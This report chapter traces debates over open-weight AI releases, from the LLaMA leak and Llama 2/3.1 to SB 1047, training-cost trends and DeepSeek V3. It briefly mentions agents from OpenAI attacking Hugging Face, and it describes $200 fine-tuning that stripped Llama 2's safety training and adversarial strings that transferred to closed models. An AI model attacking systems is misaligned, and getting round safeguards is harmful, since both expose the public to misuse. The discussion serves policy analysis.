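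On 6 June Blumenthal and Hawley (2023), the chair and the senior Republican of the US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with concerns about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks before releasing LLaMA, what it had done to prevent abuse, and how it was changing its policies. MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release* quotes their warning that open models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". Experts who spoke to VentureBeat for *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* thought the letter endangered open-source AI.

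The senators could ask Meta to be more careful next time, but neither they nor Meta could do anything about the copies. The control claim was therefore false for LLaMA from 3 March onwards. LLaMA's modest capabilities limited the practical damage. It was well behind GPT-4, and the few-projects assumption was mainly about more capable systems. The leak is still a warning about frontier models, because their weights could leak too.

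The leak and the imitations did not weaken the entry claim. Meta estimated that developing the LLaMA models took 2,048 chips about five months, or around 7.5 million chip-hours. At the rate the Alpaca group paid, at most about four dollars an hour, this would have cost up to $30 million, and it still did not put Meta at the frontier. The persistence claim was weakened only slightly. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model overtook GPT-3 almost three years after OpenAI had published it, and the imitations that seemed to match newer OpenAI models within months mostly matched their style.

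Meta did not tighten access to its weights after the leak. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company said in March it would continue its open research. In July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, whose weights almost anyone could download with Meta's permission.

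## Meta's open-weight releases and the AI safety community's response

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and this time it invited businesses as well as researchers to use them. *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) contrasted the decision with OpenAI's approach. OpenAI had once published its models but had come to think this was "just not wise".

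Llama 2 was better than the leaked LLaMA but well behind GPT-4. Its largest version scored 68.9 percent on MMLU, about five points more than its predecessor. Meta also published chat versions trained to refuse harmful requests. Meta held back a version with 34 billion parameters because it had not had time to test the model properly for safety.

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024, came much closer. Meta trained its 405 billion weights on about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the usual rule of thumb gives the training compute:

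6 × (405 × 10^9 weights) × (15.6 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 70 times as much compute as training the largest LLaMA model. Meta reported that it scored 88.6 percent on MMLU, against 88.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fortune (2024) judged that Llama had mostly caught up with its closed rivals in speed and accuracy.

Meta called these models open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objected in July 2023 because Meta restricted how people could use Llama 2 (Entrepreneur, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*). *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) describes two of the restrictions. Developers with more than 700 million monthly users could not use the model commercially without a separate agreement, and nobody could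 use its answers to train other language models. The user limit affected only a few of Meta's largest competitors. Meta kept it for Llama 3.1, a nearly frontier model, but dropped the ban on training with the answers, so anyone could now distil from the model with Meta's permission. Meta asked only that developers who published the resulting models start the models' names with "Llama".

### Why Meta gave the models away

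Kapoor and colleagues estimated that renting the chips to train the whole Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million chip-hours on newer hardware, which would have cost roughly $60 million to $90 million at two to three dollars an hour. These sums exclude salaries and failed experiments, but Meta's revenue in 2023 was about $135 billion, nearly all of it from advertising.

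Mark Zuckerberg explained the decision in a letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published the same day as Llama 3.1. His main comparison was with Linux, the free operating system. Linux started out behind the commercial versions of Unix, but it cost less and developers could change it as they liked, and it eventually became the standard for cloud computing. He expected AI to develop the same way.

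He then argued that open models benefited developers. A company could adapt a model to its own data without sending that data to a supplier, and would not depend on a supplier that might change the model or raise the price. He also claimed that running Llama 3.1 405B cost about half as much as using GPT-4o.

Zuckerberg thought openness was good for Meta for commercial reasons. Meta's applications run on Apple's phones, and he complained that Apple taxed developers and blocked features Meta wanted to offer. He didn't want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. If outsiders used Llama, they would build tools for it and chip makers would adapt their products to it, which would make Meta's systems cheaper and better. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them. Finally, Meta didn't sell access to its models,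 so giving them away didn't destroy its main source of income, as it would have at OpenAI.

Zuckerberg also expected AI to remain so competitive that publishing any one model would give away little advantage. This part of the argument depends on the lead claim being false. A company two years ahead would lose a great deal by publishing its weights, but one with several close rivals would lose little. Meta was also trying to catch up, so it had less to protect.

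His last arguments concerned the rest of the world. He wanted to keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He argued that open models should cause fewer unintentional harms because more people could examine them. For intentional harms, he compared the model with what people could already find through a search engine, and he expected large institutions with more computing power to keep small bad actors in check. He thought keeping models closed would not stop China from getting them, since its spies could steal weights from most American companies, and would mainly hurt the United States and its allies.

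The claim about large institutions is the weakest in the letter. It is plausible for spam, because a big company can run filters that no spammer can evade for long. But in some fields attack is much easier than defence, however much computing power the defenders have. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave the example of Covid-19, whose variants spread around the world in weeks while countermeasures took more than a year (*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*).

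### The protest and the case against release

Many people in the AI safety community, who worry about catastrophic harm from advanced AI, had objected to Meta's policy of publishing its model weights since Llama 2. On 29 September 2023, some of them protested outside the company's office in San Francisco. The organiser, Holly Elmore, complained that Meta, unlike the other leading laboratories, planned to keep publishing its weights, according to insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). The protesters called this "irreversible proliferation", borrowing the language of nuclear arms control. In their announcement, *Protest against Meta’s irreversible proliferation*, they also demanded that Meta take responsibility for harms its AIs caused. In the months after Llama 2's release, researchers found that people could cheaply remove the safety training from downloaded weights.

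Seger and colleagues, most of whom worked at research institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, made a careful case for restriction. They accepted that open-source software had done far more good than harm, and that existing models probably did not yet pose the most extreme risks. But they worried that models likely to appear soon might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought developers should not publish the weights of some of these models, "at least initially".

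Critics of the releases emphasized that experience with open-source software might be misleading. A volunteer can often fix a fault in an open-source program with a few lines of code, and most users install the new version. Finding out why a model behaves dangerously takes much longer, and there may be no clean fix. Even when there is one, anyone who wants to exploit the fault has a good reason to keep the old model.

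Open weights can also make closed models less safe. Researchers used the weights of Vicuna and Llama 2 to search automatically for strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, whose weights they did not have. A rule that applied only to developers of closed models would therefore not fully protect even their models.

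Seger and colleagues chose the term "highly capable" over "frontier" because a model can fall behind the frontier and still be able to do serious damage. A long lag behind the frontier would delay that damage but wouldn't make the eventual release safe. So they recommended alternatives that preserve some benefits of openness, such as releasing a model in stages or giving outside researchers and auditors special access. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures if developers did not adopt them voluntarily.

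### The pandemic hackathon

Gopal and colleagues, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to show the danger with an experiment. They asked 17 people in the Boston area, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to find out how someone could obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers chose this virus because it killed 50 to 100 million people but would probably not cause a pandemic today, since modern flu strains have given most people some immunity.

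Each participant questioned the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 and a modified version called "Spicy". An outside developer had fine-tuned Spicy to ignore its safety training, at a cost of about $200, and the researchers then trained it further on virology papers. Participants had to state openly that they were bioterrorists. Real terrorists would lie, but the researchers wanted to imitate a future model with nearly perfect safeguards, which would refuse every dangerous request. Llama 2's safeguards were weaker than that, but they could catch someone who announced a plan for mass murder.

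The chat version almost always refused these requests, while Spicy almost always tried to answer. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful. Nobody put together a workable plan in the one to three hours available, although one person came very close. Both models invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. Members of the research team got through the most accessible route with Spicy in about 30 minutes, but they already knew enough to recognise its mistakes.

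The experiment clearly shows that fine-tuning removed the refusals. It is much weaker evidence of how dangerous the model was. Participants could also search the web, and no group did the same task with only a search engine, so nobody can tell how much of their progress came from the model. The study was small and tested planning, not laboratory work, and only 11 of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely. Its conclusion about future models is an extrapolation.

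Gopal and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They claimed that more people would try if a patient tutor explained the information and helped them judge whether a plan was feasible, not that the information was unobtainable elsewhere. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure whether more people would try. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024, one by the research institute RAND and one by OpenAI, which did compare language models with the internet alone and found no significant advantage in planning a biological attack.

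The group also proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on persuading companies. In many countries, the owner of a nuclear power plant must pay for accident damage regardless of fault. Gopal and colleagues wanted a similar rule for any developer that publishes the weights of a frontier model or fails to secure them, if the harm exceeds a threshold in deaths or money. The rule would have covered a leak such as LLaMA's as well as a deliberate release. Developers would have to buy insurance, and insurers would charge more for models with dangerous biological abilities. The rule would work best against large companies with assets to lose.

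### The defence of openness

Ten days before the protest, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, presented the company's position to the US Senate's intelligence committee. In his prepared remarks, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), he said that open models let outsiders find faults and give smaller companies tools they could never build themselves. He compared a shared open model to the internet of 1992, a common standard on which an industry could grow. He also argued that the United States would improve such models faster than its adversaries could obtain and build on them. But he told the senators that not every model "can or should be open sourced", which is close to what Seger and colleagues recommended. He and Seger's group disagreed mainly about which models were too dangerous and how soon those models would arrive.

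LeCun was blunter the next month. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave AI under the control of a few companies. People who worried about catastrophe tended to think that having few developers would make regulation easier. LeCun thought regulation might be what reduced the field to a few developers, and that this would itself be catastrophic.

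More than 1,800 people signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which appeared just before the first international AI safety summit in November 2023. They included LeCun, Bruce Schneier and Aaron Gokaslan, one of the two graduates who had copied GPT-2. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but pointed out that people abuse proprietary technology too. They thought public scrutiny made technology safer, and called openness "an antidote, not a poison".

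They also acknowledged that they had different views on how developers should release open models. The statement is therefore a good argument against treating secrecy as the only route to safety, but it is little help in deciding whether to publish a particular set of weights.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues tried to make that decision easier to analyse. Their group of 25 included one researcher from Meta and others from companies and institutions that publish open models. They proposed assessing marginal risk, the harm that open models make possible beyond what closed models or existing tools such as web search already do. For example, a model that explains how a virus spreads adds very little risk if an encyclopedia explains it equally well.

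Their method has six steps, which they applied to two kinds of misuse as examples. The table summarizes their answers as of February 2024.

| Step | Finding faults in software automatically | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for faults to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know or public figures |
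| Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already use automated tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping software |
| Describe existing defences | Defenders run the same tools, and companies pay people who report faults | Platforms remove images that victims report |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Fine-tuned models let non-experts depict a specific person, and real victims exist |
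| Ask how easily people could defend against it | Models can help defenders test their own software | Nobody can withdraw the models, but platforms can act against specialised versions |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released will stay in use |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low for software faults and considerable for the images. Nobody can recall the weights in either case, but the cases differ in what attackers could already do and how well others can respond. When they applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that six of the studies were incomplete, including the pandemic hackathon. They stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it cannot establish by itself that open models increased the danger.

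The method has limits that Kapoor and colleagues mostly acknowledged. It doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, and it cannot deal with dangers nobody has thought of. They also left out AI takeover scenarios, which were among the safety community's main concerns, so the six steps could not settle the argument for people with those concerns.

The choice of baseline causes another problem. Once a company publishes a model, it becomes one of the existing tools against which people judge the next one. Suppose each new release makes a harm only 5 percent more likely than the release before. Every developer can honestly say that its own model adds little, yet after ten releases the harm is 63 percent more likely than at the start. Having more developers makes it easier for each to point to the others. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling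 frog" problem and recommends that companies or regulators fix a level of tolerable risk in advance.

### Official answers in Washington and California

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a study of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, conducted the study and received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), assessed open weights by their marginal risk. It concluded that the evidence did not show either that the government should restrict open weights or that it never should. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and keep the power to act.

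NTIA recommended, among other things, measuring how far open models lag behind the leading closed ones. Its approach depends on that lag being longer than the time officials need to notice a danger, decide and act. The agency admitted that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after developers had built or released the dangerous models.

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 FLOP. Because people can alter open models, it also assigned responsibility for altered copies. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would become responsible for the result as a developer. If they spent less, the altered copy would count as a derivative, and the original developer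 would have to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives created an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

The $10 million threshold put most of the burden on whoever published the original weights. Removing the safeguards from Llama 2 had cost only about $200. Supporters could say that the publisher was the only party able to prevent the problem, and that someone who spends $200 may be anonymous. Meta and other opponents saw this burden as a strong reason never to publish a covered model. Late amendments also softened a shutdown requirement that open developers could not have met. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that companies would have had to be able to shut down only the models they "directly control". Llama 3.1 405B fell below the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, having used little more than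 a third of that amount.

OpenAI was among the Silicon Valley opponents of SB 1047 (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024), so resistance was not confined to companies that published weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he wrote that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. One of the bill's sponsors, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, called the veto a dangerous gamble in a California State Senate press release.

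Newsom's objection is reasonable and directly challenges the control claim. But if small models are as dangerous as large ones, that suggests the bill covered too little, whereas most of its opponents in the industry thought it covered too much. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and again applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

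### Meta changes course

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg presented openness as a long-term commitment, arguing that Llama had to remain open "generation after generation" to become the industry's standard. He expected the next year's models to be among the best anywhere, but Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it appeared in April 2025. That summer, Meta spent heavily on a new team called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

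In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote about building "personal superintelligence", AI that exceeds human ability and works for each individual. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) highlighted his admission that, for safety reasons, Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Meta's commercial situation had also changed. It was spending far more on its models and hoped to lead, so it had more to lose by giving them away, as Zuckerberg's own earlier argument implied. Outsiders cannot tell whether safety or commercial interest mattered more.

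In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the new team's first model, and did not publish its weights. It partly reversed course on 10 August, when it released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a home computer with a single graphics card. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) reports that Meta released Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without the user limit of the Llama licences. But Glimmer is less than a tenth the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta built it for tasks on personal devices, not to compete with the strongest closed models.

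Zuckerberg also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, Meta's best model, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. In an accompanying essay, he repeated that a few companies should not control superintelligence, but he supported continued limits on exports of advanced chips to China. He seems to think that a government can still control chips but not weights. The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that he also said Meta would give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. This is a step towards the risk assessments that Seger and colleagues wanted, although the directors sit on the board of the company whose releases they will judge.

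### How the predictions turned out

The critics were right that releases are permanent, that users can remove a released model's safety training, and that the frontier would soon become more dangerous. In 2023 Seger and colleagues quoted Anthropic's warning that models might meaningfully help people misuse biology within two to three years. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule this out. Zuckerberg partly conceded the point when he expressed caution two months later.

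No one has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack to Llama 2, Llama 3.1 or any other open-weight model. This fits the judgement of Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA that the evidence in 2024 did not justify restrictions. It doesn't refute Gopal and colleagues, who wrote about more capable models and agreed that those of 2023 had probably not crossed the threshold. Because such attacks are rare, the lack of one so far is also weak evidence about the risk.

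In July 2026, agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Hugging Face said it had used a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. The incident gave supporters of open models an unexpected example to cite. Kapoor and colleagues had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, but in this case the safeguards on closed models hindered the defenders.

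Meta's forecasts about itself were less accurate. Its models did not become the best in the industry in 2025, and it did not keep them open from one generation to the next. LeCun expected openness to keep American developers ahead of those who built on their models. That also looks doubtful, at least for open models, where The Straits Times describes Chinese start-ups as leading. Zuckerberg was right, however, that intense competition would make any single model's advantage temporary.

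The 2023 protesters focused on persuading Meta, which was reasonable when it published the most prominent open models. When Meta did keep its best model closed in April 2026, people could still download strong models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

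## Why a given capability gets cheaper to train

A developer can catch up without downloading anyone's weights, because training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed it could reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues used these cases to introduce a simple model of how capabilities spread.

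### Access and performance

A developer's money buys a number of operations, and those operations produce a certain level of performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the amount spent on training compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance, p. Chips that do more operations per dollar improve f_h, and training methods that need fewer operations for the same performance improve f_a. Compute efficiency combines the two. Performance is directly measurable, for example as how well a language model predicts text. Capabilities, such as solving programming problems, are harder to measure and can appear abruptly as performance rises.

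An improvement in compute efficiency lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also raises the performance a given budget can buy, which they call the performance effect. If a new method halves the compute needed, a lab with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $20 million, and a lab with $100 million can train one that used to cost $200 million. The smaller lab can now build something it couldn't before, but it still has a tenth of the larger lab's budget. As long as both use the same chips and methods, and more compute always gives better performance, the larger lab stays ahead while others later reproduce everything it does.

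Both effects come from an earlier analysis of data, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which examined what would happen if AI systems could learn as much from fewer examples. Tucker and colleagues thought this would help companies with little data, but not necessarily let them catch up with companies that had a lot, because those companies would improve too and may earn more from the same improvement. For example, a system that makes people use a product 5 percent more is worth far more to a company with many users.

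### Estimates of progress

How soon smaller spenders catch up depends on how quickly chips and methods improve. Pilz and colleagues cite a study which found that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, or grew by a factor of 1.4 a year. Chips that work with less precise numbers improved this by up to another factor of ten. The study's data end before the boom that followed ChatGPT, so today's rate could be different.

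Estimates of how fast training methods improve vary much more. Researchers usually call this improvement algorithmic progress and measure it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. In 2024, Anson Ho of Epoch AI and co-authors estimated that the compute needed for pre-training fell by a factor of about 3 a year between 2012 and 2023. This became a standard figure, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on it.

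Ho then tried a different approach with another group. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They assumed that

C = k log F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they needed models of different sizes that a developer had trained in the same way, and they had enough data only for three generations of Meta's Llama. The average k was about 0.17, and b rose by about 0.3 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

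e^(0.3 / 0.17) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, the Llama 3.1 models give 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. The same calculation also gives the performance effect. A developer that never increased its compute would still have gained about 0.3 units of capability a year. The frontier gained 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

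Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated how quickly followers catch up, which neither study above was designed to measure. He tracked how the least training compute needed to reach various scores on a combined index of benchmarks changed between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was almost 60. His own best guess was 20, with a range from 2 to 200. He checked the trend against two models from the Chinese Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The later one was better and took about a tenth of the compute to train, but it wrote much longer answers and so cost more to run.

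Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, thought Scher's method was unreliable. One version gave results ranging from almost no progress at one score to a factor of nearly 20,000 a year at another. Shah also suspected that developers had tuned newer models to do well on benchmarks. But he agreed that a factor of 3 a year was too low for catch-up. The two then predicted how much compute it would take to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, a year after its release in September 2025. Scher expected about a twentieth of the original amount, and Shah about a thirteenth.

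Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates. It gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, probably between 2 and 50, but warns that the evidence is poor. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and most studies barely capture post-training. Some studies also assume that every lab's methods are equally good at any given time, which is clearly false.

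### What the estimates count

A factor of 10 a year would mean that methods improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which Epoch AI finds hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs. Better data may explain much of the difference, as *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Patel and Han, 2026) tested this by comparing the gains from newer model designs with those from newer public collections of text, and found that most of the improvement came from the text.

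Public collections of training data help capabilities spread because anyone can download them, while a company can keep a private collection to itself. Some of the best training material also comes from stronger models. When a small model learns from a larger one, researchers usually count only the small model's compute, so distillation looks like a better training method. Scher included distilled models because followers use them. His figure is a reasonable measure of how fast followers move, but it doesn't isolate the effect of more efficient training.

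Another explanation is that some methods work better at larger scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without important innovations from the previous decade. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. The large exception was the transformer, which needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the budgets of 2023 and estimated overall progress of about 2.1 times a year.

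They concluded that large developers gain more from new methods than small ones. At 10^16 FLOP, they suggest, methods may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, less than chips did. But Meta used more than ten million times that much compute for the largest LLaMA model, and they had to extrapolate their LSTM results by a factor of about 100,000 to reach the scale of 2023. The study gives a good reason to doubt that hobbyists benefit as much as companies, but it is weaker evidence about a company that can spend $10 million.

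### How long a smaller lab has to wait

The following example is illustrative. Suppose one lab spends $100 million on a model and a rival has $10 million. Both have the same chips and methods. Methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and chips double their value for money every two years, so the cost of reproducing the model falls each year by a factor of

3 × √2 ≈ 4.2

The rival has to wait until the cost has fallen tenfold:

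log 10 / log 4.2 ≈ 1.6 years, or about 19 months

If methods improve by a factor of 6 a year, the wait is about 13 months. A lab with $1 million would wait only twice as long as one with $10 million, because the cost keeps falling by the same proportion each year.

The table repeats the calculation for each estimate.

| Estimate | Yearly improvement in methods | Stated range | Wait with a tenth of the budget |
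|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | – | 25 months |
| Ho's 2024 study | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 19 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 13 months |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10 months |
| Scher | 20× | 2× to 200× | 8 months |

The wait is very uncertain, since the range from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* alone allows anything from six months to almost seven years.

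The lags that researchers have measured between the frontier and the best open-weight models are shorter than 13 months. This may be partly because some followers have more than a tenth of the leader's budget, or because methods improve faster than sixfold a year. But the highest estimates of that rate already include some distillation, so other channels besides cheaper training probably shorten the lag too.

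### Growing budgets and secret methods

The example assumes that neither lab changes its budget, but the leading labs have spent far more on each generation. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million, about 20 times as much as GPT-3. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Since chips also get cheaper, this means spending has grown about 3.5-fold a year.

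If the rival in the example keeps spending $10 million while the leader's budget grows at that rate, it needs 19 months to match this year's model and about 30 months to match next year's. Pilz and colleagues expected this because they saw most of the growth in spending among the largest investors. If the rival's budget grows just as fast and stays at a tenth of the leader's, the wait falls to about 10 months. So rising costs protect the leader only from rivals who cannot raise money at the same rate.

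Leaders can also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but almost none of GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that secret methods would spread only when someone leaked them, changed employers or discovered them independently. If the leader in the example had a method that cut its compute to a third, the rival's wait would rise from 19 months to about 28, provided the method stayed secret.

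AI systems may eventually do much of the research that improves training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that this could make a given capability cheaper to reach even sooner. Pilz and colleagues note that it could also widen the gap between the leaders and other developers if only the leaders have systems good enough to do the work.

### Ceilings and thresholds

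The performance effect helps a leader only if better performance is worth having. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spends more on the problem gains almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. Once the leader reaches it, the access effect brings everyone else to the same level.

Even when a system's performance seems close to its ceiling, small improvements can still matter. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system that succeeds at a task 99 percent of the time, so on average it completes 99 tasks before its first mistake. At 99.9 percent it completes 999, so people can rely on it for about ten times as long. In a direct contest, such as trading shares, even a tiny advantage can decide who wins.

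Capability beyond a certain level often adds little to misuse. A spammer, for example, needs only passable text. For harms like this, the leader's better models protect people only if someone uses them for defence.

The biggest spender may not reach every dangerous capability first. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year. Pilz and colleagues point out that specialised biological models like it could help someone develop a weapon. They still expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but the exceptions give some support to Governor Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

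### When the leader publishes the weights

The calculation assumes that each lab can use only the models it trains itself. If the leader publishes its weights, the wait falls from 19 months to the time it takes to download them, and the rival can spend its $10 million on improving the model. Anyone who steals the weights gets the same advantage. Falling costs would eventually have let some other developers train an equivalent of Llama 3.1 405B, but Meta's release meant they didn't have to wait.

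## DeepSeek and the labs that follow within months

In December 2024, five months after Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V3 model. DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch instead of starting from Meta's weights, and used less than a tenth of the compute Meta had used. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model scored 87.1 percent on MMLU, against 84.4 for Llama's. On MATH, a set of school math competition problems, it scored 61.6 percent, against 49.0. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests as o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold.

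### What made V3 cheap to train

In an ordinary language model, every weight helps to process every token. V3 is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 257 separate groups of weights, called experts. One of them runs for every token, and a scoring step picks 8 of the other 256. V3 therefore has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. Compute depends on the weights in use, so the usual rule of thumb gives

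6 × (37 × 10^9 weights) × (14.8 × 10^12 tokens) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

If V3 had used all its weights for every token, training would have taken about 18 times as much.

The scoring step can pick the same few experts again and again, which leaves the others poorly trained. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek's engineers instead added an adjustable number to each expert's score. They lowered it slightly after any training step in which the expert had too much work and raised it when the expert had too little.

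DeepSeek also compressed V3's attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. A model normally keeps a set of numbers in memory for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In the standard design, a model with V3's dimensions would keep 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 keeps 576 and expands them when needed, which takes some extra arithmetic. This mainly makes the model cheaper to run, but it also mattered for training R1, because that kind of training requires a model to generate a great deal of text.

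DeepSeek's third saving came from doing most of its calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits leave little room for unusually large or small values, so the engineers scaled the numbers in small groups and kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision. In trial runs on smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

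DeepSeek used 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. The model's experts are on different chips, so the engineers wrote software that moves data while the chips are still calculating. Ege Erdil estimated in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* that the chips still did only about 23 percent of the arithmetic they were capable of.

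### What the 5.6 million dollars covers

DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour rather than what it paid for its chips. Pre-training accounts for $5.33 million, and most of the rest is for teaching the model to handle longer documents. DeepSeek stated that the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries.

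Many people nevertheless compared the figure with the billions that American companies were spending. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on 27 January 2025, and some people in Silicon Valley suspected DeepSeek of understating its costs. Erdil found this implausible because the amount of training text was normal for a model of this kind and the hours matched the number of chips. If anything, he thought the cost was high for such an efficient design.

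A fairer comparison is with a single American training run. Goedecke, a programmer who blogs about AI, noted that Amodei had put the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. By that measure V3 was several times cheaper, not hundreds of times. Ordinary progress explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year, and at that rate the cost would have fallen by a factor of about three in the six months between Sonnet's release and V3's.

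### How DeepSeek reproduced o1's reasoning

OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI hid the full chain from users. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's gains in science and mathematics to a new kind of training rather than to a large increase in compute.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they got similar behaviour from V3. They gave the base model problems whose answers a program could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program rewarded correct results and answers in the required format, but nobody showed the model how to reason. The team then scored each answer against the other answers to the same question:

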